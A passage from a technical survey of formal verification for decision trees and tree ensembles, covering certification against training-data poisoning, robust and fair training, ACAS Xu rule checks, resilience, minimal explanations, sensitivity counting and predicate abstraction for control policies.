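(The paper prints 3.2 for the score of x ≤ 11, but its formula gives 4.2.)

On all 92 training sets, x ≤ 10 is a best split and puts the input 5 among mostly white numbers, so the prediction is robust. In their overview, Drews and colleagues follow only this split and find that white's share there is between 0.71 and 1. Their full definitions also keep x ≤ 4, because its lower bound of 1.33 is below 5.14. Under that split, 5 goes to the right, where there are four white numbers and four black ones, so the analysis can't determine which color is predicted. Antidote as defined would therefore return "don't know" on the paper's introductory example. That answer is sound, but the score intervals lose so much precision that the analysis can't prove the prediction robust.

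Joining the results of different splits loses more precision. In another example from the paper, there are nine training examples with n = 1, the input is 4, and the best split might be either x ≤ 3 or x ≤ 4. Splitting on x ≤ 4 leaves {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, while splitting on x ≤ 3 leaves {4, 7, 8, 9, 10}. The join contains all nine examples, now with n = 5. Antidote therefore has a second mode, the disjunctive domain, which is more precise because it keeps a separate pair for each possibility, but the number of pairs can multiply at every level of the tree.

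### How much poisoning Antidote could rule out

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five data sets with trees of depth 1 to 4. The largest had 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, in one version with grey levels and another with only black and white pixels. They checked 100 test images for these, with a limit of one hour per image.

With grey levels and a tree of depth 2, Antidote proved 38 of the 100 predictions robust to 64 malicious examples, about 0.5% of the training data. The proofs took around 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets. The tree was very small but still useful, with an accuracy of 97.6%.

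On the black-and-white version, the disjunctive domain was more precise but needed more time and memory. At depth 3 with 64 malicious examples, it proved 52 predictions robust, while the simpler domain proved only 15. The disjunctive domain took 32 seconds per image instead of 0.7, and 1,650 MB of memory instead of 150. Its average time rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4. With 128 malicious examples at depth 4, it always ran out of time, while the simpler domain proved one prediction robust.

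Grey levels made the problem much harder because they allow many more thresholds, and deleting examples creates new ones. For the values 3, 4 and 7, the learner considers thresholds at the midpoints, 3.5 and 5.5. If the example with value 4 might be malicious, the analysis must also consider 5, the midpoint of 3 and 7. At depth 3, every disjunctive run on the grey-level images timed out, even when only 0.05% of the data might be malicious.

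Antidote can fail to prove a prediction robust even when no attack exists, and it has no counterpart to VoTE's Fail outcome. The share of predictions it proves robust is therefore only a lower bound on the share that are robust. Some failures do reflect a fragile model. On Iris, a data set of flower measurements, one leaf of the depth-1 tree has equal numbers of training examples from two classes, so deleting a single example can change the label of every input that reaches it.

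Antidote certifies single trees. Drews and colleagues chose them partly because most tree learners make no random choices, whereas a random forest trains each tree on a random sample. Even with fixed samples, running Antidote on each tree and adding the intervals would be sound but imprecise, because the bounds for different trees could come from different choices of malicious examples. One tree's worst case might require examples 1 to 10 to be malicious and another's examples 11 to 20, even though the attacker added only ten. Analyses of input perturbations lose precision in a similar way when they combine leaves that no single input can reach.

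### A verifier inside the training algorithm

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, used silva to choose among candidate trees during training. Ordinary tree learning picks one split at a time by how well it separates the classes, without measuring stability. Stability is also hard to assess one split at a time. In an example from the paper, the root sends inputs with x₁ ≤ 0 to a leaf with label a and all others to a right subtree, which returns b if x₂ ≤ 0 and a otherwise. On the region with x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 0, the right subtree is stable because it always returns b, but the whole tree is unstable because it returns a when x₁ ≤ 0.

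Their tool, Meta-Silvae, is a genetic algorithm. Such algorithms keep a population of candidates, score them, and produce new ones by combining parts of good candidates and making random changes. Meta-Silvae scores a tree by a weighted sum,

φ = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · stability,

where silva measures stability as the share of sample inputs on which the tree is provably stable. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and the best survive unchanged into the next round. An attack algorithm could also estimate stability, but a tree might then score well only because the attack had missed its weaknesses. silva is complete for this task and, on a single tree, fast, because it only has to find the reachable leaves.

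In a small demonstration with 100 points in a square, the weights were 90% for accuracy and 10% for stability. An ordinary scikit-learn tree and a Meta-Silvae tree both classified every point correctly. When each feature could change by 2%, the ordinary tree was stable on 87% of the points and the Meta-Silvae tree on 94%. The ordinary tree used two extra regions to fit two points, which left other points close to a boundary. With these weights, a tree that is one percentage point less accurate scores higher only if its stability is more than nine points higher.

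Ranzato and Zanella combined Meta-Silvae trees into forests and compared them with ordinary random forests on standard data sets. On average, the Meta-Silvae forests were 3.4 times as robust, a gain of 54.3 percentage points, but accuracy was 1.8% lower. Meta-Silvae's results were also competitive with, and often better than, those of boosted ensembles that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and its models were much smaller.

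Robust trees help a forest that decides by majority vote, because the forest is stable on a region if more than half of its trees are stable there and vote for the same class. Large-spread ensembles are meant to make forests easier to verify in the worst case, which Meta-Silvae does not do. Its stability scores also come from a finite sample, and Ranzato and Zanella warn that optimising too closely for one sample could lead to overfitting.

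### Individual fairness as stability

In *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), Ranzato, Urban and Zanella applied the same method to individual fairness, the principle that a classifier should treat similar people alike. A user defines who counts as similar to a person x. The definition might allow small differences in numerical features, any value for a sensitive category such as sex, or both. The classifier is fair to x if it gives everyone in this set the same label, which is the same as being stable over that set.

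Suppose a hiring classifier rejects applicants with at most five years of experience and accepts the rest only if they are men. Two applicants count as similar if their experience differs by at most one year, whatever their sex. For a woman with seven years of experience, the region reaches both an "accept" leaf and a "reject" leaf, so the classifier is unfair to her. For a woman with three years, every similar applicant is also rejected, so the classifier is fair to her in this sense, even if rejecting her is a bad decision.

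If the sensitive category has several yes/no features, the reduced product described earlier removes impossible combinations from the region. The choice of similarity determines which kinds of discrimination the method can find. If only the recorded sex may change, a classifier can pass while relying on occupation or another feature closely related to sex.

For training, the researchers replaced robustness in Meta-Silvae's objective with fairness:

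φ = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · fairness,

where fairness is the share of people in a sample for whom the verifier proves stability. On standard data sets from fairness research, the resulting trees were fairer than ordinary decision trees and random forests. They were also considerably smaller, which makes it easier to see why a tree treats two people differently.

The objective has to include accuracy because a classifier that gives everyone the same label is perfectly fair by this definition. The weights given to accuracy and fairness also matter. In the census data that TreeCert used, about 75% of people have the more common label, so a constant classifier has an accuracy of 0.75 and a fairness of 1, while the ordinary tree had an accuracy of 0.86. With equal weights, the tree would score higher than the constant classifier only if it were fair to more than 89% of people. With weights of 90%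 for accuracy and 10% for fairness, it would need to be fair to just over 1%.

The fairness score, like the robustness percentages for MNIST, applies only to the sample it was measured on. A high score does not guarantee fair treatment for applicants outside that sample, because such a guarantee would require a proof over the whole input space.

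## From single inputs to explanations and system rules, 2021–2026

Engineers often need a rule that holds in every situation of a given kind, including those no test example covers. VoTE can check such a rule with its existing search, because the user chooses both the starting box and the property checker.

### Ten rules for a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu, an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It was designed around a very large table that scores each advisory for every combination of distance, speed and other variables, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. To save space, researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks, each covering a separate part of the input space. Katz and colleagues then wrote ten rules that the system should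 satisfy. Under rule 8, for example, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the system must either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict".

In their 2021 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted trees for the same job and checked them against the ten rules. The original training data was not public, so they sampled two million inputs for each of the 45 parts and used the networks' advisories as labels. The networks break some of the rules, so they replaced every example that broke one. For each part, they trained a model of 200 trees of depth 10 on half of the data, and every model was more than 95% accurate on the other half.

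To verify rule 8, the user starts with a box that contains every state to which the rule applies. The property checker returns Pass if only the two allowed advisories could still win, Fail if neither could, and Unsure otherwise. The same advisories are acceptable throughout the box, so the search always reaches a verdict if it has enough time.

| Rule | Models checked | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
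| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 5, 8 and 10 | 1 each | 3 | 0 |
| 6, 7 and 9 | 1 each | 0 | 3 |

Of the 175 checks, 168 passed. That total overstates how well the models followed the rules, because four of the rules account for nearly all the checks. Six rules held wherever they applied, and four did not. Some models broke rules that every training example obeyed.

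Most checks took about a second on one processor core, but rule 7 took about half a minute and rule 8 about ten minutes. Memory use never exceeded 209 MB. On MNIST, by contrast, VoTE had left 68 images undecided with 150 boosted trees of the same depth. The aircraft models take far fewer inputs than the 784 pixels of an image, so their trees share features more often, which probably explains much of the difference.

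Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the ten rules as sanity checks that fall well short of a complete safety argument. The proofs also apply only to the boosted trees, not to the networks or the original table, which give different advisories for some inputs.

### Robustness that depends on a lucky test set

Most classifiers have no written list of rules, and the usual evidence is still a robustness percentage on a test set. In *Beyond Robustness* (2021), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues object that this percentage depends on which examples happened to be in the set. They made 100 variants of each test set by moving every example to a random point nearby. On breast-cancer data, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and moves of up to 0.07, a seven-tree forest's robustness ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%. Its accuracy ranged only from 94.1% to 95.6%, partly because the researchers kept only variants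 on which accuracy stayed roughly the same.

They propose a stricter measure called resilience. Let N(x) be the set of points that could have been sampled in place of x. A classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and stable on every z in N(x). The definition requires only stability on the neighbours because their correct labels are unknown.

The paper's example tree tests x₁ ≤ 10 at the root, x₂ ≤ 5 on the left and x₂ ≤ 8 on the right. The attacker may change one feature by at most 1.

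| Leaf | Label | Where in the leaf an attack can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 5 | +1 | x₂ > 4 |
| x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ > 5 | −1 | x₂ ≤ 6, or x₁ > 9 and x₂ ≤ 8 |
| x₁ > 10 and x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | x₂ > 7, or x₁ ≤ 11 and x₂ > 5 |
| x₁ > 10 and x₂ > 8 | −1 | x₂ ≤ 9 |

Suppose the input (8, 3.8) has the correct label +1, and N contains all points within 0.5 of it in each feature. The attacker can raise x₂ only to 4.8, so the tree is robust on this input. But the sample could just as easily have been (8, 4.2), where an attacker can raise x₂ to 5.2 and change the label. The tree is therefore not resilient on (8, 3.8). It is resilient on (8, 3), because the attacker cannot change the label even from the neighbour (8, 3.5).

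### Finding the stable regions without test data

Calzavara and colleagues compute the unstable regions from the tree alone. Their analysis attaches "symbolic attacks" to each node, each consisting of a box of original inputs, a box of altered inputs that reach the node, and the cost of the alteration. At the root, both boxes are the whole space and the cost is 0. In the example, the left child gets two symbolic attacks. One covers inputs with x₁ ≤ 10, which reach it unaltered. The other covers inputs with x₁ in (10, 11], where the attacker lowers x₁ into (9, 10] at a cost of 1. That uses up the budget, so the attacker cannot change the input again lower in the tree.

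At the leaves, the analysis looks for inputs that reach one leaf when unaltered and a leaf with a different label after an attack. The boxes of such inputs contain every point on which the tree is unstable, so the tree is stable everywhere else. A classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and N(x) lies entirely in the stable region.

A forest that votes can change its label only if at least one of its trees does. The analysis of a forest therefore starts with the symbolic attacks found for the individual trees and evaluates the forest on both boxes of each attack. It discards an attack if the forest gives the same label throughout both boxes, and keeps it if the two boxes have no possible label in common. Otherwise it splits the box of original inputs near a threshold and tries again. Stopping early is safe, but leaves a larger region marked as possibly vulnerable. Calzavara and colleagues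 don't call this abstract interpretation, although it also relies on boxes, sound bounds and refinement.

The table gives results for the breast-cancer data. The attacker could change one feature by 0.15, and neighbours were within 0.05 of the test example. "Robust" means trained with TREANT, an algorithm designed to resist evasion. The lower bound on resilience comes from the analysis, and the upper bound from taking the worst sampled neighbour of each test example.

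| Model | Training | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tree, depth 5 | ordinary | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| 1 tree, depth 5 | robust | 94.1% | 79.3% |
| 9 trees, depth 3 | ordinary | 94.1% | 88.9–93.3% |
| 9 trees, depth 3 | robust | 95.6% | 86.7–88.9% |

Robust training improved robustness here but not resilience, which fell by eight points for the single tree. This is plausibly because the algorithm kept the training examples only just out of the attacker's reach. On the other two data sets, about diabetes and RNA, the robustly trained models still did better on both measures.

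The analysis took less than a second for single trees of up to depth 15. It took seconds for an ensemble of 9 trees, but about 16 minutes for one of 17, using 20 threads. With 17 trees, the estimates improved little after about 120 rounds, so the analysis could have stopped early without losing much precision.

For the attackers in these experiments, an ordinary verifier could also decide resilience exactly. Suppose the attacker can change one feature by up to δ, and N(x) contains all points within ε of x in each feature. A series of single-feature changes of at most δ leads from x to any neighbour without leaving N(x), and the attacker could make each of these changes. If the classifier is stable on every neighbour, none of the changes alters the label, so all the neighbours have the same label as x, and so does every point the attacker can reach from them. These points fill one box per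 feature, in which that feature differs from x by up to ε + δ and the others by up to ε. The verifier can therefore decide resilience by checking whether every point in these boxes has the correct label. If the attacker can change every feature at once, a single box of radius ε + δ is enough.

VoTE and silva can check such boxes for ensembles much larger than 17 trees, but the analysis of Calzavara and colleagues needs only one run to cover any test set and any choice of neighbours. An operator can also use the stable region after deployment, by having the classifier return no answer for any new input outside it.

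### Explanations as boxes

A robustness check lets every feature vary a little, but to check an explanation, a verifier fixes some features and lets the others take any value. Törnblom and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that refuses a loan to someone with a low income, low education, some missed payments and no criminal record. In their example tree, low education and missed payments are enough for a refusal, whatever the applicant's income or criminal record, so those two features explain the decision.

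Suppose the classifier gives the input (c₁, …, c_n) the label d. A set of features E is a valid explanation if every input that agrees with (c₁, …, c_n) on the features in E also gets the label d. It is minimal if removing any feature makes it invalid. If each feature is assigned a numerical cost, a minimum explanation is a valid explanation with the lowest total cost. A hospital could, for example, assign high costs to features that patients would not understand.

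To check validity, VoTE runs a verification task on a box in which each feature in E has the point interval [c_i, c_i] and every other feature has (−∞, +∞). It determines whether every point in the box has the label d, refining the box tree by tree when the first bound is inconclusive. Törnblom and colleagues call this procedure an oracle, a component that returns yes or no and that other algorithms can call repeatedly.

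One such algorithm, the deletion filter, begins with every feature in the explanation, frees them one at a time, and restores a feature if freeing it makes the explanation invalid. The paper's example is a classifier that returns "true" if x₁ and x₂ are both at most 0, or if x₃ is at most 0. Two trees can represent it. Tree A returns 1 if x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, tree B returns 1 if x₃ ≤ 0, and each returns 0 otherwise. The label is "true" if the sum of their outputs is above 0.5. The input to explain is (0, 0, 0), which is labeled "true".

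| Step | Free features | Tree A | Tree B | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free x₁ | x₁ | [0, 1] | 1 | [1, 2] | valid, so x₁ stays free |
| Free x₂ | x₁, x₂ | [0, 1] | 1 | [1, 2] | valid, so x₂ stays free |
| Free x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | inconclusive at first |

In the last step, VoTE splits the box by both trees and finds a piece with x₁ > 0 and x₃ > 0, where the sum is 0 and the label is "false". The filter restores x₃, and the explanation is {x₃}.

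The explanation depends on the order in which the filter tries the features. If it starts with x₃, it can free x₃, because x₁ and x₂ are still fixed at 0 and tree A returns 1. It must then keep both x₂ and x₁, which gives the explanation {x₁, x₂}. Both explanations are minimal, but {x₃} is smaller. If x₃ had weight 5 and the other features had weight 1 each, {x₁, x₂} would be the minimum explanation instead.

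One pass is enough because the box only grows as more features become free. If freeing a feature lets a counterexample into the box, freeing it later would let in the same one. The filter therefore calls the oracle at most once per feature and can skip features that don't appear in any tree.

### The speed-up and what it was measured against

Törnblom and colleagues compared their oracle with two earlier methods, one using an SMT solver and the other a MaxSAT solver, which looks for an assignment that satisfies as many weighted logical clauses as possible. They tested the methods on 21 boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 to 4, 7 to 60 inputs, and 2 to 11 classes. There were 3,665 predictions to explain.

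| Depth of trees | MaxSAT, total time | VoTE, total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 2.4 hours | 65 seconds | 132× |
| 6–8 | 57 hours | 85 seconds | about 2,400× |

The SMT solver was slower still on the harder models. On one data set of handwritten digits, it took up to 2,776 seconds to produce a single explanation, while VoTE took at most 0.62 seconds.

The 2,400-fold figure is therefore for models that the researchers retrained with deeper trees. VoTE's time hardly changed between the two rows, so the larger factor comes almost entirely from the MaxSAT method slowing down. VoTE's developers ran both comparisons on ensembles of 50 trees and checked the answers. VoTE and the SMT solver gave the same explanation in all but two cases. The researchers suspect those two differed because the solver uses real numbers where the classifier uses floating-point numbers. The MaxSAT method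 often gave different explanations, probably because it tried the features in a different order.

### More than 100,000 ways to explain one prediction

With a fast oracle, Törnblom and colleagues could also list all the minimal explanations of a prediction. They used MARCO, an algorithm that keeps a logical formula describing the feature sets it has not yet settled. A solver picks a set from the formula, and the oracle tests whether the prediction stays the same however those features vary. If it does, MARCO adds features to the set until no more can vary without changing the prediction. The remaining fixed features are a minimal explanation, and MARCO rules out all subsets of the free features. If the prediction can change, MARCO removes as many features from the set as it can while a change is still possible, then rules out every set that contains the features left.

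On five of the 21 data sets, at least one prediction had more than 100,000 minimal explanations. The highest count was 132,654, for a model that classifies sonar signals using 50 features. The true maximum may be higher, since MARCO finished within the one-hour limit per prediction for only about 85% of the predictions. By contrast, a model of DNA promoters used only one of its 58 input features, so every prediction had the same explanation.

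Far fewer explanations were as small as possible, with at most 609 for any sonar prediction. To find one of these, the researchers developed m-MARCO, a version of MARCO that skips any set of features that could not lead to a smaller explanation than the best so far. It found a smallest explanation for about 94% of the predictions in 297 hours of processor time, compared with 651 hours for listing every explanation. A branch-and-bound method from research on neural networks found one for 49% in 1,994 hours.

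These counts weaken the case for calling any one minimal explanation "the" reason for a decision. The order in which the deletion filter processes the features determines which explanation it returns, so an organisation could choose an order that keeps an embarrassing feature out of the explanation. A cost function at least makes the choice explicit, but someone has to set the costs, and in these experiments every feature had a cost of 1.

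As in robustness checks, the box can contain inputs that cannot occur in practice. An explanation may therefore include a feature only because an impossible input would otherwise get a different label. The shortest explanation for real inputs may then be shorter than the one VoTE finds.

### Comparing two inputs

If a valid explanation leaves out a feature, changing that feature alone cannot change the label. So if some explanation of a rejected application leaves out the applicant's sex, the decision would have been the same for an otherwise identical person of the other sex. This settles individual fairness for one applicant. To settle it for every possible applicant, a verifier has to consider all pairs of inputs that differ only in the sensitive features. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, call a model sensitive if two such inputs have scores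 that differ by more than a chosen amount.

Analysing two copies of the classifier on a box with twice as many features can produce false counterexamples, because a box lets all its features vary independently and so cannot require the two applicants to have the same income. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone with an income above 5 and ignores sex, and incomes range from 0 to 10. The smallest box that contains all pairs of equal incomes is [0, 10] × [0, 10], which also contains the pair (3, 8), where only the second applicant is accepted. Ordinary refinement makes this worse, because it produces the piece [0, 5] × (5, 10], where the labels always differ, and reports a counterexample with two different incomes.

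Splitting both copies at the same threshold avoids this. The trees can tell two incomes apart only if a threshold lies between them, so the verifier needs to keep only the pieces in which both incomes are on the same side of every threshold. In the example these are [0, 5] × [0, 5] and (5, 10] × (5, 10]. The labels agree throughout both pieces, which proves that the classifier is fair. The drawback is the number of pieces. If feature i has m_i thresholds, the trees divide the input space into

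(m₁ + 1) × (m₂ + 1) × … × (m_d + 1)

regions. With 20 features and only four thresholds each, that is already about 10¹⁴.

A relational domain can express the equality directly. Octagons, for instance, allow the constraints x_i − x'_i ≤ 0 and x'_i − x_i ≤ 0, which together mean that x_i = x'_i. When a split limits the income in one copy to at most 5, the equality implies the same limit for the other copy.

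Boxes are enough, however, if the verifier stores the shared features only once. Let r stand for the features on which the inputs agree, and s and s' for the two values of the sensitive feature. The difference between the scores is

D(r, s, s') = f(r, s) − f(r, s').

Each tree in f appears twice in D, once using s and once using s' with its outputs negated. This makes D an ordinary sum of trees, with one extra feature for each sensitive one, so VoTE's search applies to it without change. Proving that |D| never exceeds G shows that the model is not sensitive at that level. In the income example, let the tree return −1 for incomes up to 5 and +1 otherwise. Its two copies first give [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], but after one split at 5, the sum is 0 on both sides. The drawbacks are that the ensemble is twice as large and the search starts from a box covering the whole input space, instead of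 a small region around one input.

### Counting sensitive regions

Tools built specifically for sensitivity use other methods, and Naik and colleagues describe two. One translates the problem into pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. The researchers who built it also proved that the problem is NP-hard. The other uses mixed-integer programming, handles more than two classes, and looks for pairs of inputs that resemble real data. Both tools stop after finding one pair.

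One sensitive pair of inputs is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general, and requiring a model to have none is often unrealistic. Calzavara and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which researchers could verify stability over the whole input space only for models they had trained to be stable. Naik and colleagues therefore count the sensitive regions. Two inputs are in the same region if no threshold of any tree lies between them. A region is sensitive if the model's output changes by more than G when the sensitive features cross at most a given number of thresholds and the other features stay the same.

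Their small example has two trees and two features, with two thresholds per feature, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 regions. The sensitive feature may cross one threshold, and G is 80. When the other feature is below 2, moving the sensitive feature across its threshold at 3 changes the output from 70 to −15, a difference of 85, which exceeds G. No other permitted move changes the output by more than 80. The two regions connected by this move are therefore sensitive, and the other seven are not.

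Naik and colleagues use algebraic decision diagrams to count regions in larger models. These diagrams are graphs of yes/no tests that lead to numbers, and they save space by sharing identical parts. Each threshold becomes one test. Adding up the diagrams of all the trees gives an exact count, but the combined diagram soon exceeds the available memory. Their tool, XCount, instead handles each permitted pair of positions for the sensitive features separately. For each pair, it removes the branches that those positions make unreachable and builds a diagram for the difference between the two outputs.

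The same region may appear in several of these smaller problems, so adding the counts would overstate the total. XCount keeps a random sample of the regions it has found, removes duplicates as it goes, and estimates the total from the sample. The user chooses the margin of error and confidence level. In the experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

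The benchmark had 3,194 problems from ten data sets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each tool had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. XCount solved the most problems, 1,552, which is just under half. An exact general-purpose counter, Ganak, solved 721, and an approximate one, ApproxMC, solved 579. Using a single diagram for the whole ensemble solved only 153.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But a share of regions is a poor substitute for a share of applicants, because a narrow region between two close thresholds counts as much as a wide one, and many regions may contain no realistic applicant. The count of sensitive regions is better suited to comparing versions of a model. For example, the researchers report that it falls when training includes regularisation, which discourages overly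 complex or extreme models.

### Rules about a sequence of decisions

Each of the ten aircraft rules applies to a single advisory, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of advisories. A classifier is called a policy when it repeatedly chooses actions and each action changes the next input. To prove that a policy never leads to an unsafe state, a verifier has to account for every possible sequence of actions.

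Predicate abstraction, a form of abstract interpretation for this task, groups states by which of a few conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. A description is a set of possible combinations of truth values for the predicates. The abstraction α maps a set of states to all the combinations that occur in it, and γ maps a set of combinations to every state that has one of them. They form a Galois connection because, for a set of states X and a set of combinations A, α(X) ⊆ A and X ⊆ γ(A) both mean that every state in X has a combination in A.

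The analysis starts with the combinations of predicate answers found in the starting states. It adds every combination that the policy can lead to next from these, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. This is a fixpoint calculation, which verifying a single prediction does not require. It always ends, because p predicates have at most 2^p combinations.

In an invented example, a tree ensemble controls a water tank that overflows above level 8. The policy fills the tank by 1 if the level is at most 6, and otherwise drains it by 2. The only predicate is "the level is above 8", which is false at the start. Filling could cause an overflow only from a level above 7, but the policy never fills at those levels. Draining lowers the level. The predicate therefore stays false, so the policy is safe.

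Each step of the analysis searches a given group of states for one in which the ensemble chooses a given action and that action leads to another given group. If the conditions on the state form a box, this is the same as finding an input with a given label in a region, which a tree-ensemble tool such as Veritas can do. Conditions that relate several variables need extra constraints, or an SMT or mixed-integer solver.

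A predicate abstraction can also raise false alarms. Suppose the policy fills the tank at any level up to 7.5, and the tank starts empty. The level is then always a whole number, so the policy fills up to 8 and drains from there, and the tank never overflows. But with its single predicate, the analysis must include a level of 7.5, from which filling leads to 8.5. Adding the predicate "the level is a whole number" removes the false alarm but doubles the number of possible combinations.
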